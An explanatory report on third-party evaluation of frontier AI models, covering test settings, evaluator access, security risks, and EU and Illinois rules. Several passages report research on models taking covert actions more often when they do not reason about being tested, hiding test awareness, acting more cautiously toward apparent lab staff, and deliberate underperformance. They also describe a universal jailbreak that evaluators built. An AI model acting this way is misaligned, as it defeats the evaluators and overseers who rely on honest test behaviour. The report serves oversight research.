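# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: matching test settings and keeping the evaluator independent

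## What outside evaluators do and who they are

A third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model is a test of one of the most capable models by an organisation that did not build it. The model's developer runs its own tests and publishes many of the results when it releases the model. Outside evaluators check those results, compare models from different developers, and look for dangerous abilities or weak protections that the developer missed. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote in its first year of testing, gives two main reasons for a government to fund this work: an outsider without a conflict of interest can verify companies' safety claims, and officials need to know what the systems can do. The institute also warned that the science was too new for any evaluation to certify a system as safe.

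The value of an outside result depends on whether it can be fairly compared with the developer's published number, and on how free the evaluator was to find and report unwelcome results.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores what the model produces. Besides the model and the tasks, it needs a harness, a budget and a scorer. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs, is a simple example. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 657 tasks in areas such as finance, sales and customer support, carried out in simulated versions of apps like Gmail and Salesforce. The harness, which many evaluators call a "scaffold", is the software around the model. Here it gives the model its instructions and lets it find and call the apps' interfaces; other harnesses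 also give a model memory or retry failed steps. The budget limits how much the model can do, in this case to one attempt at each task and at most 50 turns. Other evaluators cap money, hours or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The scorer here is a set of programmed checks on the apps' final state. A task scores zero if the model has broken something it should have left alone. Otherwise the score is the percentage of the task's objectives that the model completed.

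Each of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same. Without the zero rule, the same work would score higher, and a cap of 200 turns might let a slow but careful model finish tasks that the current cap cuts short.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measures the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems scored by running tests on the model's code. Switching only the harness changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. Two evaluators could therefore test GPT-5 competently on the same problems and publish noticeably different scores. The set of problems may also differ between evaluations that use the same benchmark name. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Simple question-and-answer tests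 are less sensitive. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance with so few questions. The harness matters most when a model has to use tools over many steps, as it does in much of the current testing for dangerous abilities.

Some evaluations rely less on automatic scoring. In expert red teaming, specialists probe what a model will do and whether its protections hold. The AI Security Institute found this more revealing than automated tests, but it took so much labour that its testers usually tried each scenario only once. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies show what a given level of model ability means in practice,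 which a percentage score on a set of questions cannot show alone.

### Who the evaluators are

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

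Apollo Research specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of aims that its developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024, and *About Apollo* describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission, and building a separate product arm to sell tools for monitoring AI agents.

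SecureBio evaluates biological risk and has assessed several models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio had two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model and ran the newer one on four sets of biology questions at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. That checkpoint outperformed every other model SecureBio had tested on a test of practical virology. This result depends on the checkpoint and reasoning setting as well as the questions.

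Transluce, a nonprofit lab, mostly builds tools for other evaluators. Its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* lists METR, Apollo and several developers among the users of Docent, Transluce's software for analysing records of what agents did. Transluce also runs its own experiments. In one, reported by the journalist Jacek Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), it kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. Tests that are recognisably an evaluator's may therefore make a model seem more cautious than it is with ordinary users.

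Governments have their own evaluation teams. The UK's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. Its early work covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. A state body can draw on national security information that a private evaluator would not have. The institute also published Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) divides CAISI's testing into general abilities, such as software engineering and mathematics, and cyber, chemical and biological abilities that could be used for harm as well as good. CAISI is also drafting guidance on evaluation methods because consistent practices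 "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run the same benchmarks, or standard task sets, on many models and publish the scores side by side. They usually access the models through commercial interfaces. This approach provides broad, consistent comparisons, but it is less suited to finding out how much a determined expert could get one particular model to do. Commercial firms have also recently begun evaluating models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio.

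### Confirming, challenging and adding expertise

Developers want different things from these organisations. In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorted third-party assessments into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. It drew on what its members do or have considered doing.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The most direct way is replication, in which the evaluator reruns the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring. Evaluators usually do this only for results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. Replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, and the Forum admits that both are often hard to get. An evaluator can also review the method without running any tests, or check the argument from test results to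 the conclusion that a model is safe to release.

OpenAI chose a review of method for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company deliberately trained the model to be more capable of harm, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI instead showed assessors its methods and outputs over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations, and explained why it rejected others. Such a review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

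To check whether a finding is robust, the evaluator uses its own methods. METR uses its own tasks to measure autonomous work, Apollo uses its own tests for scheming, and red teams attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might. Reaching the same conclusion by two different methods is better evidence than reaching it twice by the same method, because different methods are less likely to share a flaw. The scores from different methods will not match, and only replication produces a score that can be compared directly with the developer's.

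Supplementation fills gaps in what the developer knows. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version that answers even harmful requests. The experts scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. Supplementation can improve a developer's assessment a good deal, but it is the weakest of the three as an outside check because the developer still draws the conclusion.

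### What a test can show

An evaluator also has to decide what claim the test should support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) distinguishes between claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare. Each kind of claim requires different test settings.

To learn what a model can do, the evaluator should give it the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. Evaluators call this elicitation. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with good ones, so its failure is weak evidence of the limit of its ability. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, a method that keeps the important information as the record of the work grows. Refusals interfere with such a test because a model that declines a task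 has not shown whether it could do it. Evaluators of cyber and biological risk have therefore tested OpenAI's models both with and without safety measures.

In a test of safeguards, the developer hopes the model will refuse. The evaluator needs the filters, monitors and refusal training switched on, as they will be for users, and puts its effort into the attack. How strong the attack should be depends on the attackers the safeguards are claimed to stop. The AI Security Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI gave them. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak in place from one turn to the next. Testing only simple prompts could have shown only that the model resisted simple prompts. Giving the attack an unrealistically large budget, on the other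 hand, makes the danger look greater than it is.

A comparison needs fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. METR measures time horizons this way. When it enlarged its task suite and moved to new evaluation software, it reported the change and tested models again, so that new scores would not differ from old ones merely because the test had changed. A shared harness may lack something that one of the models needs, but Epoch AI notes that tailoring the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult. Three different results can all be correct if a model fails a task in a comparison, completes it under strong elicitation and refuses it in the finished product.

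OpenAI is an interested party because it wants evaluators to include a run through Codex, its own product, whenever they test its models' abilities. It also suggests Codex, which is open source, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. The reasoning about settings is sound without that recommendation. OpenAI left out claims about whether a model tends to misbehave of its own accord, which is most of what Apollo studies, because the harness's effect on those tests is less clear.

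### Two meanings of "independent run"

The phrase "independent run" causes confusion because evaluators use it both for a repetition and for a test by an outside organisation.

The first meaning is statistical. Models answer with some randomness, so the same model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Repeated runs are independent if nothing from one run carries over to influence another. Averaging *n* such runs divides the random variation between runs by the square root of *n*, so 16 runs cut it to a quarter. Epoch AI tests most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond for this reason and shows the remaining uncertainty on its charts. Artificial Analysis uses "independent run" in a related sense when it says that models complete each task of one benchmark in an independent run, without access to their earlier submissions.

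In its second meaning, "independent" describes runs by organisations other than the developer. Epoch AI uses the word this way when it reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent runs. Both ideas appear in a single line of a chart by Artificial Analysis, which has "5 attempts per task" next to "Independently benchmarked by Artificial Analysis".

A test can have independent runs without an independent evaluator, or the reverse. A developer can repeat a test 16 times and report a very stable average that no outsider has checked, while an outside organisation can run the test once and publish a score that depends a good deal on luck. Repetition also does not correct a mistake common to every run, such as a scorer that marks correct answers wrong. An outside evaluator will catch that mistake only if it inspects the scorer or uses a different one.

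### From agreement to publication

An ordinary evaluation before release begins with a contract. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, regardless of the results. The evaluator and developer agree which risks to examine and what access the work needs. The developer then gives the evaluator access to an early checkpoint, sometimes with selected results from its own tests, a version with fewer safeguards, or the model's reasoning traces, which are the text it produces while working towards an answer. Few people at the evaluator may know about the work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with unreleased models known only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. The evaluator connects the model to its harness and starts testing. In the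 AI Security Institute's early plan, automated tests took a few days; worrying or surprising results led to one or two weeks of manual testing, and the most serious cases to several weeks of expert red teaming. The evaluator then checks the scores, reads samples of what the model did and drafts its findings. OpenAI reviews the draft for confidential material and factual errors, and its contracts require written approval before the evaluator publishes. The developer usually summarises the findings in the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, and the evaluator may publish a longer account of its own. Until recently, evaluators often did this work on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises this as too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is still training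 a model or using it internally.

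## What access evaluators receive and what the law requires

An evaluator can test only what the developer lets it access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into the model itself, information about the model, and time. More of one only partly makes up for a lack of another. Three days is hardly enough time to study a model's inner workings, for example, and an evaluator that can use only the finished product may never learn what the model can do without its filters, even in two months.

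### The parts of access

The released model is the version that customers use, with its refusal training and usually with classifiers, which are filters that check prompts and answers. Testing it shows what a customer could get from the product. To measure ability without refusals getting in the way, the evaluator needs a helpful-only model with the classifiers switched off. Some developers offer a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training as an assistant. It has no trained habit of refusing, but it follows instructions poorly, so a low score may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly. Earlier checkpoints let the evaluator start before the final version exists, but the developer may keep changing the model, so the results may not hold for the released version.

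Evaluators also differ in which outputs they can see. At minimum, they see final answers. A reasoning trace can show that a model with a low score refused the task or misread it, which the answer alone may not reveal. An evaluator may also see token probabilities. Before choosing each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. An evaluator who can see them needs fewer trials. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful one-word answer once in fifty tries. Twenty trials would miss it about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), while the probabilities would show the 2% chance after a single query. This method is much less useful for long tasks with tools, where a model can reach the same result by countless routes.

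Activations are the numbers that the model's layers pass to one another as they process a text. Researchers can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that looks for internal signs of behavior such as lying. Gradients show how the output would change if an input or a parameter changed slightly. An attacker can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to break the safeguards, instead of guessing as an ordinary user would have to.

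A developer can share information about its training data, the settings of the deployed product, its own test results and its safeguards. The least it can offer about test results is a yes-or-no statement, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Sample sizes and methods are more useful. Full transcripts are even more useful because they show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before a conversation, can also explain a result if it contains the rule that made the model refuse.

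Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; classifiers on or off | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training; safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal tests | Obvious dangers and weaknesses |
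| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; classifier responses | Tool and sampling settings; detailed methods behind the developer's results | Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out; specific gaps in safeguards; more precise scores |
| AL3, "white-box" | Activations, gradients and all logits; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the classifiers | Contents of datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; the thresholds at which filters act | Hidden behaviour that prompting misses, including deliberate underperformance; errors in the developer's own results |

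Fine-tuning here means a short period of extra training, which can bring out an ability that safety training has suppressed. Evaluators get at least 20 business days of testing at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think frontier developers could offer AL2 now, since it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements, can probably handle the remaining risks. AL3 is more experimental, because the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models, and by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model.

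### How poor access leads to wrong conclusions

An evaluation produces a false negative when it misses a dangerous ability or tendency. Limited access can cause this, as Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on the o3 model shows. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, and edited its reasoning traces as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read replies would have reported the 13.2% and could not have discovered the higher rate. Cutting text from a trace may disturb a model in other ways, so 24.2% may not be the true rate in ordinary use. But removing and inserting the passages moved the rate in opposite directions, as expected, so the editing alone is unlikely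 to have caused the change.

A false positive is an overestimate of what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator has one week and a set of published hacking exercises. The model solves most of them, and the evaluator reports that the model can break into well-defended networks. If the training data contained the exercises and their solutions, the model may have recalled the answers. Information about the training data would let the evaluator check this. With three more weeks, the evaluator could write new exercises and repeat any tests the model might have passed by luck.

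### What evaluators have had in practice

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared developers' practices, relying heavily on the companies' own survey answers. Its entries for four models show how much evaluators' access varied.

| Model | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Over two weeks, at most three | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Nine organisations |
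| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | About a week or less | Early snapshot, through an interface that stores no content | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Over three weeks, at most five | Preview version with safety filters off | None |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | Over five weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | None |

The evaluation period listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues. Even AL1 calls for twenty business days (four working weeks), which is more than the evaluators of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. With three weeks or less, an evaluator mostly has to reuse existing tests, because it has no time to design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. xAI reported the longest period but named no evaluator, so outsiders can't ask anyone how the time was used. Google DeepMind gave its testers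 higher query limits than its customers get, but a limit can still restrict how often an evaluator repeats a test.

OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5 as well as the final launch candidates, and xAI released the same version that its evaluators had tested in the last round. Both sets of outside results therefore had a good chance of applying to the product that customers received. But outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, too late to inform the decision to deploy it internally. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside evaluation for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

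None of the four companies in the table reported giving an outsider activations or token probabilities. OpenAI has offered evaluators versions without safety measures in 2026, but this still counts as black-box access. Anthropic itself conducted the best-known studies of the internals of 2026 models, which were on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### The case for access to internals

Apollo Research wants outsiders to be able to do such studies too. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that black-box tests are losing value as evidence about loss of control because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Evaluators now look for signs of this evaluation awareness in the reasoning trace, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. Anthropic used probes and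 related tools on Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the trace, the only kind an outsider reading the traces would have found.

Apollo also argues that safety training can suppress the expression of a bad goal without removing it from the model's internal states, and that training hides signals less easily in activations than in text. It therefore asks for at least raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also asks for steering, which Anthropic used to reduce the activity inside its models associated with recognising a test. Anthropic then saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo wants any developer that does this in its own tests to let outside evaluators do the same. More generally, it says outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's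 own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Apollo has an interest in the outcome because deeper access would help it sell better evaluations. Its main evidence about activations comes from a developer's laboratory, and outsiders may not get equally clear results in a few weeks. Probes can also give false readings, for instance by responding to the formal wording of test questions instead of the model's recognition of a test. Still, the o3 and Mythos Preview results show that black-box tests can greatly understate a problem. The proposal for equal access is also fairly easy to apply, because developers already describe many of their own methods in system cards.

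### Security risks and remedies

Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting access. An evaluator with token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and one that works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine such risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and 39 experts. In a matrix of access types and security risks, they rate a risk high if the access is a main means of attack, medium if it helps an attack noticeably, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited.

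In the matrix, even ordinary querying carries a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk of theft, the latter because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers (distillation). Permission to read the model's internals brings a high risk of stolen weights and accidental leaks. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, and access that continues after the agreement ends. Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning and edits to activations as such changes, so part of the access Apollo regards as a minimum falls in their highest-risk category. Access to the developer's own evaluation results carries a high risk of accidental exposure and low or medium risks otherwise.

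The remedies are mostly familiar from other parts of computer security:

- **Theft:** the developer can keep the weights in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that allows work on data without letting anyone copy it out. It can also log and review sessions.
- **Tampering and jailbreaks:** evaluators can fine-tune an isolated copy and agree in advance how they will report what they find.
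- **Stolen or forgotten logins:** hardware keys make passwords less useful to a thief, and accounts can expire automatically when the evaluation ends.
- **Leaks:** contracts can require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data.

Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator can run many white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work on the developer's premises. Secure enclaves are less ready for routine use because they are still inefficient for very large computations.

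There is little evidence that evaluators cause harm. The closest case in the RUSI paper is from February 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other examples involve hackers, insiders or misuse by customers, and none involves a safety evaluator stealing a model. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

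Google supported the RUSI project, and the paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's. Hurel and colleagues argue for making outside access workable. But Google is one of the companies that decide how much access to grant, and the matrix rates only the dangers of granting access. It leaves out the dangers that an evaluator will miss without that access. A developer that used the matrix alone would nearly always have a reason to give less access.

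The paper also borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 but defines them differently. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning traces and the system prompt in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place both in AL2. If a report says an evaluator had "AL1 access", readers therefore can't tell whether that included either one unless the report names the version.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models on the European market. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Its drafters describe it as a voluntary tool in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and developers may comply by other adequate means. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce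 them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, commits companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators in addition to their own testers. The evaluators' work is part of the full risk assessment that a developer completes before putting a model on the market. The assessment covers four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

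The Code allows two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has reason to consider acceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that adds no material risk. The developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially. Because the exemption relies partly on comparing scores, the new model may seem to qualify when it doesn't if the developer tests it with a weaker harness or a smaller budget than the old one. The reference model can be one that was on sale before the Code appeared, even if no outsider had ever tested it.

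The other exemption applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The European Commission's wording on access is flexible. Evaluators should have "adequate" access, including "as appropriate" to activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also have relevant information about training data and past results, and enough computing power and engineering support. The text lists all the main kinds of white-box access but does not specify when a developer must provide them. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum that the Code accepts, but concede that others may interpret it differently.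 The text gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues treat it as a requirement. A developer that allowed ten days would need a good explanation, but would not automatically be in breach.

The Code has a stricter rule on logging, which bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train later models on them and spoil the test. The rule limits one of the RUSI remedies, because a developer needs the evaluator's consent to check the prompts and answers in its sessions for signs of theft.

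The Commission has much stronger powers when it does the testing. *Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if other information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can do this itself or appoint independent experts, and can fine a developer that fails to provide access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. Access may include source code, model weights and the computers that run the model, and may go beyond what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging when needed to protect the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life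 Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

An evaluator that a developer hires does not get these powers. METR or SecureBio could use them only if the Commission appointed it as an expert, and until then the softer terms of the Code apply. The AI Office is also developing a way to score outside evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's October 2026 workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes the Office's current views, which may still change.

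### What Illinois will require

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the first American state law to require an outside audit of frontier developers. The law applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York also regulate such companies but do not require an audit.

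The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must start filing disclosure statements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit duty and the duty to have a published safety framework both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that grows into the law's scope later will have 90 days before its audit duty begins. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to arrange an audit.

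The auditor will examine whether the company obeys the law rather than test what a model can do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the details in its engrossed version, which predates the signed law. Each year the auditor would judge whether the developer had substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The auditor would be entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer could require the auditor to read them on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

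The bill does not specifically entitle the auditor to query a model, see its activations or have 20 days with a checkpoint. Developers would have to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but the bill sets no minimum for that involvement. A developer whose framework promised very little outside testing could do very little and still pass its audit, as long as it reported this accurately.

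## How test settings are matched to a published result

When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported that the model answered 65% of GPQA-Diamond's questions correctly. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI believes that different test settings caused the gap, but it couldn't tell which ones, because scores are often published without the prompt or temperature used.

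An evaluator who wants to use a published baseline tries to use the same test settings. If the evaluator tests the same model as the developer did, the two scores should then agree apart from chance, and a remaining gap suggests that one side made a mistake. If the models differ, the gap shows which one does better.

### Settings that have to agree

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published official guidance on matching test settings, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. The guidance leaves most questions about agents, including harness design, to other works, so an evaluator of agents also has to draw on the experience of organisations such as Epoch AI and OpenAI. Two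 scores are comparable only if the settings below match, or if the evaluator has good evidence that a difference doesn't matter.

| Setting | What has to agree | How a mismatch shifts the score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact saved version of the model | In either direction; a version tuned for the test scores higher than the one customers get |
| Task-set version | Release number, subset and number of tasks | Correcting faulty tasks tends to raise scores; adding harder tasks lowers them |
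| Prompt | System prompt, instructions and required answer format | Usually little on simple questions, more on long tasks |
| Harness and tools | Agent software, tools, internet access and computer resources | Missing tools or memory lower the score; internet access can raise it by exposing answers |
| Reasoning effort | The named level, such as medium or high | More effort generally raises the score |
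| Sampling parameters | Temperature and limits on the choice of tokens | Usually slightly, in either direction |
| Budget | Tokens, turns, time or money per task | A tight limit cuts off unfinished work |
| Number of attempts | Trials per task and the rule for combining them | Crediting the best of several attempts raises the score |
| Scorer | Answer key, test programs or judging model, and the treatment of missing answers | A strict scorer lowers the score and a lenient one raises it |
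| Safeguards | Refusal training and filters, on or off | Refusals make the model seem less able |
| Provider | The company and software that run the model | Faults usually lower the score |

A product name is not enough to identify a checkpoint. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it mentioned in the announcement. Developers could download only a different version, which ranked around 32nd when LM Arena added it. Safeguards can cause a similar mismatch. If a developer measures ability with a helpful-only model and an outsider then tests the finished product, the outsider will count refusals as failures and report a lower score.

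FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard and mostly private mathematics problems, shows why the version of a task set matters. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the set, and its June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models kept roughly the same order on the new version but all scored higher. A new model's version 2 score could therefore look like progress over an old model's version 1 score even if the two models were equally good. For its combined benchmark index, Epoch AI scales up version 1 scores to allow for the faulty problems, and uses only the version 2 score when a model has both.

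A benchmark's budget can also change over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models were reaching it increasingly often. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records the change under a new version number. Epoch AI retested only some recent, strong models, so the other models' scores still reflect the smaller limit.

Prompts differ even on simple tests. Epoch AI examined four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found four prompt wordings and three default temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, though answers can vary even at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Such differences matter little for recent reasoning models, but older models sometimes failed on format alone. In Epoch AI's runs, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the scorer gave no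 points for answers in the wrong format, including some that a more forgiving scorer would have marked correct.

The computer an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six different allowances of computing resources. If the memory limit has no slack, the system shuts down a task that briefly exceeds it, even if the model would have solved the task. *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (gu-log, 2026), a commentary on the experiment, reports that the difference between configurations can reach 6 percentage points in extreme cases. It quotes Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points between models until evaluators have documented and matched the configuration.

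A higher reasoning setting can also change how many answers an evaluator gets back. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and reported the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the missing answers as failures would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize kept the high-effort result off its leaderboard because answers that came back sooner were more often right, so the 37 were probably not a fair sample.

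A model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets. GPT-5 Pro solved six of FrontierMath's 48 private Tier 4 problems in one run through ChatGPT's web app and six in another through the programming interface, but not all the same ones. Each run scored 13%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports a combined score of 17%, which credits every problem the model solved at least once. Evaluators call this rule pass@2, or pass@*k* for *k* attempts. An evaluator who compared a single run with the published pass@2 score would find a four-point gap unrelated to the model's ability.

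### Providers that serve the same model differently

Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and an evaluator usually sends its questions to one of them. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Epoch calls the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models.

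The causes were mostly mundane. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived at once, and Epoch AI's test counted the resulting errors as wrong answers. Others returned empty replies or cut off long ones, in some cases because the real length limit was lower than the advertised one. A fault between OpenRouter, which passes requests on to providers, and Amazon Bedrock stopped the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120B from arriving, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores could have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help this model.

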